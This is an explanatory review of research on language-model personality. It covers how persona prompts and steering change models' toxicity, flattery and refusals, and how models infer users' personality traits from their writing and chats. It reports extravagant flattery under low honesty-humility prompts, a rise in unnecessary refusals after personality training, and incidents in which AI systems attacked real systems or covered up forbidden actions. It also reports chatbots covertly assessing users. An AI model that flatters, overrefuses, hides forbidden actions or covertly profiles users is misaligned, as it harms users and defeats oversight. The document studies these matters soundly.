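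Researchers have since tried to find out which traits are dangerous by setting them in models. In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a test that sorts people into 16 types and that many psychologists consider poor. They tested Chinese and English versions of models with about 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had fine-tuned to each type. Models of different types scored similarly on general knowledge and mathematics but differed on toxicity, privacy and stereotypes.

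Activation steering could also change these scores. Moving one model from "judging" (orderly) to "perceiving" (flexible) improved its privacy score by about 43% and its fairness score by about 10%, relative to their starting values. However, toxicity got worse in all three models the researchers steered. The links between traits and scores also depended on the language, with more "perceiving" models better at privacy in Chinese but worse in English.

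The evidence on agreeableness is more consistent. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used prompts to assign high or low levels of the six HEXACO traits to three models. The models then continued 1,199 sentences chosen because they tend to elicit offensive text, and a classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be toxic.

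| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.2 | 6.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.2 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.1 | 10.6 | 36.7 |

Part of the benefit of high agreeableness may come from having any persona at all. For Llama, 11 of the 12 personas lowered toxicity, including the careless and insincere ones. Their average toxicity was about 14, which is a fairer comparison for the agreeable persona's 9.1 than the original 21.2. The only exception was low agreeableness, which also increased bias in questions about social groups in all three models, though by less than 5 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

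Toxicity scores can also miss excessive flattery. When Wang and colleagues assigned low honesty-humility to models, the models flattered extravagantly. On a second set of texts, about professions, religions and other groups, the share of GPT-4o mini's continuations that were clearly positive rose from 34.5% to 92.0%, while toxicity barely changed. A flattering model probably poses a greater risk of manipulation than an offensive one, and a filter for offensive language would not catch the flattery.

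In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B the same kind of adjective prompts that Serapio-García and colleagues used, at the extreme setting. Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered the models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. Prompting for high extraversion reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

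The drop for low conscientiousness is less alarming than it looks, because the models may have been playing someone who gets answers wrong. The prompt told them to be extremely careless and negligent, and their general knowledge scores fell substantially too. One of the tests also measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a lower score on it would normally count as safer.

The effect of combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism is harder to dismiss. The combination lowered GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral judgements by 26.4 points and Llama 3 70B's by 22.0, while their general knowledge scores fell by less than 3. But a model playing the role of a nasty person well would also choose the wrong options in an ethics quiz, and Fitz and colleagues didn't test whether the models would act on such judgements. They also acknowledge that they used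 only one wording of the prompt and that small changes to it might produce different results.

Personas can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, but training on personality statements may strengthen them. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to reject 66 statements such as "I insult people", even when the researchers disturbed the models' internal activity to make them agree. None of the statements described a dangerous request, yet after training, Qwen3 8B complied with almost no harmful requests and did almost as well as before on tests of ability.

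After this training, the model refused 66% of harmless requests that merely sound suspicious, up from 53%. A standard method that trains on harmful requests raised the rate to 99%. The correct answer to every training statement was "I do not agree with this statement", so the models may have learned something closer to a general readiness to say no than to a kind or conscientious character. The small rise in unnecessary refusals fits this explanation.

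### How far a trained character reaches

Most of these experiments used small models and tested them soon after the change. Anthropic has much more experience shaping a character that many people use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company increasingly needs to study its models' internals to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. This suggests that even Anthropic can't yet reliably predict the result from the training alone.

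If a trained trait appears only in situations similar to those in the training data, a model could do well in a personality interview and an ethics quiz but still behave badly as an agent with access to real systems. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Unwanted traits sometimes spread far beyond the training material. Merzouk and colleagues cite research by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on narrow material unrelated to character and found that the models became broadly misaligned. Developers therefore can't assume that a good trait will carry over to new situations or that a bad one will stay limited to the situation in which it first appeared. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitoring models' internal activity for misbehaviour that the models don't put into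 words.

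## The case that models can read a person's personality from text

Proponents argue that ordinary writing contains enough information for a general-purpose model to estimate someone's Big Five scores without training for the task and at almost no cost. In the best experiments, a model's estimates agree with people's own questionnaire scores about as well as the judgements of people who know them do. Most of those experiments used text in which people talked about themselves. The agreement is much weaker, though still present, when the text comes from people asking a chatbot for help.

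### From counting words to learning from Facebook

Psychologists first looked for personality in text by counting words. In 1999 James Pennebaker and Laura King used a program to count how often students used different kinds of words in their writing, then compared the counts with the students' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. More neurotic students used more words for negative emotions and fewer for positive ones. The correlations between word use and personality were weak, rarely reaching 0.2.

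Much larger datasets came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that ran from 2007 to 2012. Users could take a genuine Big Five test, get immediate feedback, and donate their profiles, status updates and Likes to research. This gave researchers questionnaire scores and online records for the same people.

They used these data to train programs to predict the scores. In the simplest version, the estimate for a trait is a weighted sum:

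$$\hat{T} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m$$

Here $x_1$ might be how often someone writes "party" and $x_2$ how often they write "sorry". The computer calculates the weights that best reproduce the questionnaire scores of people in the training data, and the researchers then test the formula on people who weren't in that data. The words don't need an obvious connection to the trait, since the weights come entirely from the data.

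In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) estimated personality from the Facebook Likes of 86,220 volunteers. The computer's estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of Facebook friends. The computer was more accurate than a typical colleague with only ten Likes, and than a typical spouse with 300.

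That famous result came from Likes rather than from text. When Park and colleagues trained a program on the language of more than 66,000 myPersonality users, its estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.26 to 0.41 depending on the trait, averaging 0.37. This was still good for the time. According to *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, the program approached or exceeded the accuracy of human judges who had limited information.

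### Estimating traits without labelled data

Most people could not build such a program because it required labelled data (text from people whose questionnaire scores are known). A company that wanted to profile its customers first had to persuade thousands of people to take a personality test and share their writing. It had to repeat the work for any trait the test left out.

A company can ask a large language model to rate someone's personality from their posts without first training it on examples. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested this zero-shot method on 1,000 adults from the myPersonality data, each of whom had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. The researchers gave the posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 20 at a time, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. They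 averaged the ratings over the ten batches, then repeated the process twice and averaged the results of the three runs.

The table shows how closely the estimates correlated with people's own scores.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 |

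The average correlation across both models was 0.29. At that level, a person the model places in the upper half on a trait has about a 59% chance of belonging there. Park and colleagues' average of 0.37 would raise this to only 62%, so years of data collection gave a fairly small advantage over a prompt of a few sentences.

The models also didn't need much text. Two hundred posts of about 17 words each come to roughly 3,400 words, the length of a long magazine article, and most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before the models had seen all of them. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and the batches of 20 were a way around their limits on how much text they could read at once.)

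Peters and Matz don't know which clues the models used. Most of the posts didn't mention the writer's character, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about how certain kinds of people spend their time and express themselves. This fits the finding by Schoenegger and colleagues that models are very good at predicting which questionnaire answers go together.

Other early tests of ChatGPT produced similar results. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) found that ChatGPT was competitive with human raters on short texts by 155 Czech speakers, so the ability isn't confined to English. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text.

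Zero-shot estimation still needs labelled data, but only to measure its accuracy. When a prompt is applied to a new kind of text or a new group of people, the scores look equally credible whether or not they are accurate.

### A chatbot that asks the questions

Unlike a model reading old Facebook posts, a chatbot can ask for the information it lacks. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans chat with GPT-4 for 15 messages each and then fill in the 60-item BFI-2. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the experiment was about.

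The researchers gave the chatbot one of three prompts. In the first, they told it to get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits, without revealing the evaluation or letting the conversation feel like an assessment. In the second, they told it to get to know the user and get a sense of their character. In the third, they told it only that it was a helpful assistant. They told half of the participants to chat as they would with someone they had just met, and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked. GPT-4 then read each transcript and scored the user's traits three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

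| Chatbot's prompt | Average *r* (range across traits), users told to converse | Average *r* (range across traits), users free to do anything |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's traits | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.59) | 0.45 (0.25 to 0.64) |
| Get to know the user | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.37) | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.32) |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.21) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |

Fifteen messages to a chatbot that was quietly assessing the user's personality produced better estimates than 200 Facebook posts. Changing the chatbot's prompt made a very large difference, but changing the instructions to users made no significant difference. How much people reveal therefore depends mainly on the prompt, which the company writes in a commercial product.

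The second prompt also produced friendly conversations about the user's life, but its estimates were only about half as good, probably because it didn't name the five traits the chatbot should look for. A chat about someone's holiday can last 15 messages without touching on whether they finish their work on time.

Users didn't seem to mind being assessed. They rated these conversations about as natural, pleasant and engaging as those with the chatbot that was only getting to know them, and rated the helpful assistant the least natural and humanlike of the three. But none of the six rating questions asked whether they suspected the chatbot was evaluating them, so the ratings don't show that the assessment went unnoticed.

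Each of the six conditions had only about 94 people. A correlation of 0.44 for a single trait would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.59, so the ranking of the traits within a condition is uncertain. But the difference between the first prompt and the third is much too large to be due to chance.

The helpful assistant's results are the most relevant to everyday use, and they are poor. An average correlation of 0.12 gives a 54% chance of placing someone in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. Peters and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because their prompts were simple and the conversations were short. In everyday use, someone who has used a chatbot for a year has sent it far more than 15 messages.

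### Spoken thoughts and video diaries

People also reveal their traits when they aren't answering questions. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), some participants said aloud whatever came into their minds, and others kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the participants on the Big Five from their words.

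The models' scores agreed with people's self-reports at least as closely as several established benchmarks did, including ratings by people who knew them and programs trained specifically for the task. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, they predicted stress, social behaviour and whether someone had received a psychiatric diagnosis or sought treatment. These predictions are evidence that the scores capture more than how people fill in personality questionnaires.

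There were just over 160 participants in total. The University of Michigan announced that the AI often matched people's views of themselves better than friends or relatives do, but this comparison is indirect. The researchers didn't collect ratings from the participants' friends or relatives, so they used typical figures from earlier research on other people.

Those figures are not very high, so matching them is easier than it sounds. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, which applied the same method to symptoms of mental illness, reports an average correlation of 0.42 between models' ratings and self-reports. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person, such as friends, relatives and clinicians. The models based their ratings on a few minutes of audio, whereas a friend has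 usually known the person for years.

Wright and colleagues got the best agreement by averaging the scores of all the models. This works whenever different models make partly different mistakes. If each of *k* models correlates with the self-reports at *r*, and any two models correlate with each other at *c*, the average of their scores correlates with the self-reports at

$$r_{\text{avg}} = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

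Suppose that seven models' ratings each correlate at 0.35 with people's measured traits and at 0.6 with one another. The average of their ratings would then correlate at 0.43 with those traits, a considerable gain for six more requests. If the models agreed with one another perfectly, averaging would gain nothing. Running one model three times, as Peters and Matz did, helps less because its ratings were nearly the same each time.

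Whether zero-shot models beat trained ones depends on the kind of trained model. In the Michigan study, zero-shot models did far better than older text-analysis methods. But *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that zero-shot scoring performed worst among the methods it compared on written answers to open questions, and that accuracy rose with more sophisticated and more customised models. Zero-shot models have mainly made a decent estimate easier to get, and anyone who has labelled data can still do better by fine-tuning a language model on them.

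### Twenty short conversations and a questionnaire

If a model can get people to talk and score what they say, it might replace the questionnaire. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33 people, mostly young and educated. Each had 20 brief conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four per trait, and then completed a 50-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool.

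The opening questions were about concrete events and choices. One, for agreeableness, was about the last time someone had asked the participant for a favour. Another, for conscientiousness, was about something the participant had needed to get done that week and how it had gone. The model asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the participant had sent ten messages. A second model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the five traits.

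| Trait | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 |

The average is 0.46, almost the same as in the live chats with the assessing chatbot. With 33 people, the confidence intervals are very wide. The interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64, so the true value could be anywhere from negligible to excellent.

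Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods' scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism as statistically equivalent. They compared only the group averages and found no significant difference for those traits, but their test could easily miss a real difference in a sample this small. Even identical averages wouldn't mean that the methods agree about individuals, since a model could get the average right and still rank people in the wrong order. The correlations are better evidence, and all of them are below the 0.60 that Serapio-García and colleagues asked for between two tests of the same trait.

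Participants gave the conversation-based scores and the questionnaire scores similar accuracy ratings, about 4 out of 5. That would matter to a company choosing between the two methods, because people who accept their results are unlikely to complain. But the ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since the same people gave similar ratings to two sets of scores that often differed.

A model needed 20 conversations to approximate what a 50-item tick-box questionnaire measures in a few minutes. Its advantage is with people who haven't agreed to take a test or would answer one dishonestly. Researchers at Mainz University found that chatbots could infer traits from people's written self-descriptions. They suggest that employers could use models to form an initial impression of job applicants, but warn that the reliability of such methods is unclear.

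### What 668 people had told ChatGPT

In all these experiments, people spoke or wrote for a study, or posted for friends. Millions of people now tell chatbots things they wouldn't share in either setting. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected real ChatGPT histories from 668 people to find out what such records reveal, and reported the work in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and also took a standard personality test, according to the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Their histories contained 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person.

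The ETH Zurich researchers sorted the chats by subject and recorded what kinds of personal information people shared. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to assign users to one of three groups on each trait. The study tests whether everyday chats contain information about personality at all, which the poor results for the helpful assistant had left in doubt. It isn't evidence about zero-shot models, because it used supervised learning, like the earlier work with Facebook data.

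The trained models did better than chance in several cases, but not all. When they worked from chats about relationships and personal reflection, their accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. For example, if guessing were right for a third of people, the models would be right for 48%.

That would be a good result. When three groups are equal in size and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of people that a program places correctly depends on the correlation between its estimates and the real scores:

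| Correlation | Placed in the correct third |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 49% |

On these assumptions, 48% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Chats about relationships would then reveal roughly as much about a user's extraversion as a conversation with a chatbot designed to assess the user.

News reports focused on a higher figure, an accuracy of up to 61%. With three equal groups, that would require a correlation of about 0.75, far above what even guided conversations achieve. It is more likely that the groups were unequal. If the largest group held 42% of people, a program that always chose it would be right 42% of the time, and a 44% relative improvement on that would be about 61%. The two headline figures could then describe the same result. The 61% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people a program could place correctly by guessing.

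Reporters also disagreed about which traits were easiest to detect. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is the opposite end of neuroticism, so they disagree only about the other trait, which could be because they ranked the traits by different measures. For a trait where 55% of people fall into the largest group, an accuracy of 61% is only 11% better than always guessing that group. For a trait where every group holds a third of people, an accuracy of 48% is 44% better than guessing. The chats therefore reveal more about the second trait, even though its accuracy is lower.

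The subject of a conversation affects how much it reveals about extraversion. Someone who describes a quarrel with a flatmate or asks how to make friends in a new city reveals more about their social life than someone who pastes in a spreadsheet formula. RBC-Ukraine adds that chats about religion helped to reveal conscientiousness. This is compatible with Desmarais's report that conscientiousness was the hardest trait to predict, because a trait can be hard to detect in most chats and easier in a few. These details call for some caution, because five traits and many subjects produce dozens of combinations, and the strongest results will look impressive partly by luck.

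Desmarais reports that longer histories also led to better predictions. Peters and Matz had found that the benefit of extra Facebook posts soon levelled off, but most status updates are about the writer's own life. In a chat history, the revealing conversations may be scattered among hundreds of requests for recipes and code, so a program needs more of the history to find them.

Larger models might do better. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, and can process only a few hundred words at a time. A current model could process months of conversations together and detect, for example, that someone has asked for help with the same overdue tax return four times. Nobody has yet compared the two on these 668 histories, so the size of any gain is unknown.

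There is some evidence that a model not trained for the task can infer other personal characteristics from real chat histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The model's weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, though it did much worse for some groups than others. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

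Demographic facts are easier to infer than traits. A Brazilian who writes in Portuguese reveals their country in every message, and no comparable clue reveals agreeableness. But the study shows that much can still be inferred about a person after their explicit statements about themselves are deleted. For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also compared the chats with Google and YouTube histories. Search queries revealed more about religion and income, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference. An advertiser who already has someone's searches would therefore learn something new from their chats.

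Cögendez and colleagues see influence as the main danger, for example through messages written to suit the reader's personality. According to Desmarais, they consider the risk to any one person fairly small but warn of major risks at large scale. The arithmetic supports this warning if the person using the estimates can choose whom to target. Suppose a model estimates extraversion for a million people with a correlation of 0.3, and a campaign selects the 100,000 with the highest estimates. About 71% of those selected will actually be more extraverted than average, compared with 50% of a random selection. With a correlation of 0.12, the average for users of the helpful assistant, the share would be about 58%.

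## The case that these readings are too weak or biased to rely on

A model that scores the same person twice usually gives nearly the same answer, which can make its estimates look more trustworthy than they are. In several recent tests, estimates that hardly changed between runs were also almost unrelated to how people described themselves. Sceptics argue that nobody should base decisions on these estimates, but that depends on the decision, since errors that would be unfair to a job applicant may matter little to an advertiser targeting a million people.

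### 555 interviews

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults from earlier research on coping with stress. Interviewers had asked about recent experiences, and the transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words. Of these adults, 518 had also completed the BFI-10, a short version of the BFI with two statements per trait. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model score each person from 1 to 5.

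The answers were highly repeatable. When GPT-4.1 mini scored 50 of the people three times, agreement between runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across traits, where 1 means identical scores. But the highest correlation with self-reports was 0.25 for a trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single statement. For the statement "is outgoing, sociable", every model's correlation was negative. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance, never exceeded 0.11.

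Giving the models more text helped only up to a point. When they read only the first 100 words of an interview, most correlations were below 0.06. Correlations peaked at about 0.22 with the first 1,000 words, and the full interview did not improve them. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably improve accuracy, and it made them disagree with one another much more.

Zhu and colleagues think the models mistake a passing state for a trait. One participant described a week of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and a model rated their extraversion at 4.5, while the participant's own score was 2.0. People make this mistake too, and one week is a small sample of anyone's behaviour.

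The test may have disadvantaged the models because the researchers used a standard software list to remove common words from the transcripts, including "I", "am", "not" and "very". "I am not very sociable" would become "sociable". But this can't fully explain the weak results, because the same team later gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form and the results were just as weak.

### What training adds

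Two further papers cover the same 518 people, so they aren't independent evidence, but they compare prompting with training. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports no correlation above 0.26 with any method, and estimates that were often off by more than a point. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on 80% of the participants and tested on the rest. The table shows correlations with self-reports.

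| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini, prompt only | GPT-5 mini, prompt only | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.72 would be extraordinary, and it suggests that the interviews contain information that prompted models miss. But the participants came from five separate studies, including one of firefighters and one of first-year students, and each group answered different questions. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could score well just by recognising the firefighters. This seems unlikely to explain the whole correlation, because group membership would have to account for half of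 the variation in conscientiousness, but it could explain part of it. Calculating the correlations within each group would settle this.

The two papers' results also conflict. Both used the same OpenAI program to turn the transcripts into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and fitted the same kind of regression, but the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.07 in the first paper and 0.48 in the second. Each test covered only about 100 people, and results that vary this much need repeating on new participants before anyone relies on them.

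Prompting did much worse here than in Wright and colleagues' study of spoken thoughts and video diaries. One reason is that the interviewers steered people towards particular events, while Wright and colleagues' participants talked about whatever they liked. Wright and colleagues also used seven commercial models that were probably stronger than the small ones in the interview research, and averaging the scores helped.

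### Essays, Facebook and Reddit

In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) gave models a simpler task, judging whether a trait is present in a text or absent. The texts were 2,467 student essays, the merged Facebook updates of about 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit texts. GPT-4 and four small open models judged the five traits in a total of 135 experiments. The open models were tested with both a short prompt and a longer one that described the trait in detail.

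The researchers scored "present" and "absent" separately with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the people who belong in a category and puts few others there. Both categories reached 0.5 in only 13 of the 135 experiments. The best result was for Mistral 7B, which judged agreeableness from Facebook posts correctly 61% of the time, compared with 54% for calling everyone agreeable.

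A model can judge a trait correctly in most cases without being able to detect it. Llama 3.1 8B was right about Facebook users' openness in 63% of cases, but it answered "present" for 82% of the open users and also for 82% of the others, so its answers contained no information about who was open. It was right more than half the time only because 70% of the users counted as open.

This test was hard and in places odd. The typical Reddit text had 25 words. The short prompt told the open models to evaluate the text rather than the person, so a model could correctly mark extraversion "absent" in a sociable student's essay about homework. All five models are now old, and GPT-4 received only a short prompt.

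Still, the skeptics and the optimists differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. GPT-4 judged agreeableness in the essays correctly 59% of the time. We should expect the same accuracy from a correlation of 0.29, the average that Peters and Matz reported as evidence that models can infer personality. Di Cursi and colleagues describe similar performance as unsuitable for use.

Some of the much higher accuracies in this field come from a flaw in the data. Dolan (2025), in *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds*, reports that researchers in Barcelona trained language models to detect Myers-Briggs types from forum posts. The models did well largely because posters named their own types, and performance fell sharply when the researchers masked those mentions. The same kind of model, trained on student essays with Big Five labels, was only moderately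 accurate, but it relied on words that made more sense, such as "family" and "home" for agreeableness.

### Errors that recur

An estimate from weak evidence should stay close to the average. If a model's ratings correlate with real scores at 0.29, the best guess for someone it rates two standard deviations above average is only 0.58 standard deviations above. But this caution can also make a useless estimate look accurate. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier report on the interviews, found that DeepSeek's answers bunched between 1 and 3. DeepSeek had some of the smallest errors, yet its correlations with self-reports were often near zero or negative. GPT-4.1 mini's smallest average error for a trait was 0.54 points, on openness. People's openness scores had a standard deviation of 0.63, so if they followed a bell curve, giving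 everyone the average score would have produced a slightly smaller error, about 0.50.

The longer prompts in Di Cursi and colleagues' study made models answer "present" more often, whether or not the person had the trait. Di Cursi and colleagues also report that earlier research found this bias. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, for example, GPT-4 often rated people high on a trait and rarely low.

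The direction of the error varies, however, so a company can't fix the bias by subtracting the same amount from every score. In the interviews, models rated far too many people high on agreeableness and conscientiousness. But *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, which used the posts of 1,214 Italian Facebook users, reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro underestimated both traits. This difference may be partly because the interview participants, unusually, rated themselves below the midpoint on both traits.

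A reader who likes someone's tone may also assume that the person is organised, calm and open-minded, which psychologists call a halo effect. The clearest evidence of this effect in language models comes from *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), in which a model's simulated respondents scored too high on desirable traits that should have been unaffected. Models may show the same effect when they read real people's writing, which would help explain their errors about gender.

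In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz's study of 1,000 Facebook users, women rated themselves slightly higher than men on agreeableness and clearly higher on neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference in agreeableness and missed the one in neuroticism. They also rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, where the self-reports showed no such difference. A halo effect would produce this pattern if women's posts sounded warmer and the models counted warmth in favour of every desirable trait. The models' errors were also smaller for women and younger people on several traits.

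A bias like this has large effects among the highest scorers. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the published statistics imply that women score higher than men on agreeableness by about 0.15 standard deviations in self-reports and 0.86 in the models' ratings. Women would make up about 56% of the most agreeable tenth based on self-reports, and about 83% based on the models' ratings. An employer who used the models' ratings to choose agreeable staff would be selecting largely by gender.

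### The limits of self-report

All these comparisons treat a person's questionnaire score as the truth, but the score contains errors. As with the human ratings in Contreras's study, the highest correlation any estimate can reach is the square root of the score's reliability. In the interview research, Cronbach's alpha for the BFI-10 ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, so even a perfect judge of personality could reach only about 0.65 on openness and 0.83 on conscientiousness. Dividing by this ceiling to correct for the error raises GPT-4.1 mini's correlation for conscientiousness from 0.25 to 0.30. The same correction in the Italian study raised the best correlations from 0.13–0.23 to 0.18–0.31. It may even be too generous, because short tests often cover a broad trait with two quite different statements, which lowers alpha without making the total equally unreliable.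 Questionnaire error therefore explains some of the gap between these correlations and a perfect one, but not most of it.

Self-reports can also be consistently wrong. Someone who calls themselves reserved may strike everyone else as outgoing. According to *LEX-EC* (2026), models agree less with self-reports than with individual human ratings, so they may partly detect the impression a text makes on others. In the Italian study, the two models' estimates correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, far more than with what people said about themselves. The shared estimates may reflect real traits that the questionnaires miss or stereotypes common to both models. Ratings by friends and records of behaviour could help distinguish these explanations.

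### How accurate an estimate has to be

Suppose that a model's ratings correlate with people's real scores at 0.29, and that both follow a bell curve. The 59% chance of placing someone in the correct half then comes from this formula:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.29}{\pi} \approx 0.59$$

By the same formula, an employer who relied on the model to pick the more conscientious of two job applicants would be wrong 41% of the time. If the model puts an applicant at the 90th percentile for conscientiousness, the best estimate of their real score is 0.37 standard deviations above average, with a 95% chance that it lies between about the 7th and 99th percentiles. That range is only 4% narrower than the range for an applicant the model hasn't rated.

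The employer presumably values conscientiousness because it wants good work, but conscientiousness correlates with job performance at only about 0.20. If the model's rating is related to performance only through conscientiousness, the rating and performance correlate at 0.29 × 0.20, or about 0.06. An employer using the rating to choose between two candidates would then pick the better worker about 52% of the time. A specialised program would help only slightly. Matšenas and colleagues cite InterviewBERT, which other researchers developed using over 3 million job-interview transcripts. Its correlations with HEXACO traits averaged 0.37.

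An advertiser who wants to reach extraverts would see the same ratings very differently. In a bell curve, the top tenth of people average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the advertiser picks the tenth whom the model rates highest, those people's real extraversion will average 0.29 × 1.755, or about half a standard deviation above the mean.

To see what that is worth, imagine an advertisement that gets a response from 1% of people, and suppose that each extra standard deviation of extraversion adds 0.3 percentage points. (These figures are invented.) The advertiser can afford to contact 100,000 people out of a million:

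| How the advertiser chooses | Expected responses |
|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 |
| By the model's ratings | 1,153 |
| By people's real scores | 1,527 |

The average gain from selecting people is proportional to the correlation, so the model provides 29% of the gain that perfect knowledge would. An advertiser doesn't need to be right about any particular person, since a wrong guess only wastes a message, but an employer's wrong guess harms the applicant who is rejected.

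Fraud works in a similar way. About 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above average in neuroticism. Among the 10% of people the model rates most neurotic, about 6% would be. A fraudster who targeted this group to find very anxious people would be wrong about 94% of targets, but would still find them more than two and a half times as often as by chance.

Without the correlation, these benefits disappear. At a correlation of 0.12, the average for people who were simply using a helpful assistant, the advertiser would get 12% of the possible gain. GPT-5 mini's readings of extraversion from the interviews correlated at −0.09 with self-reports, so choosing at random would work better than using them. Buyers of such ratings can't know which case applies unless they test them on the right kind of text.

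### Whether a profile helps to predict choices

Even a perfectly accurate profile is useful for prediction only if the traits it describes are related to what a person will do. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of 42 students at a Chinese university who had completed the BFI. Each student played six rounds of a game similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of five GPT-4o agents, for 1,260 rounds in all. Each agent displayed an extreme level of one Big Five trait. Before each round, the student and the agent could talk, and students often promised to cooperate. Eight open models then predicted the students' choices.

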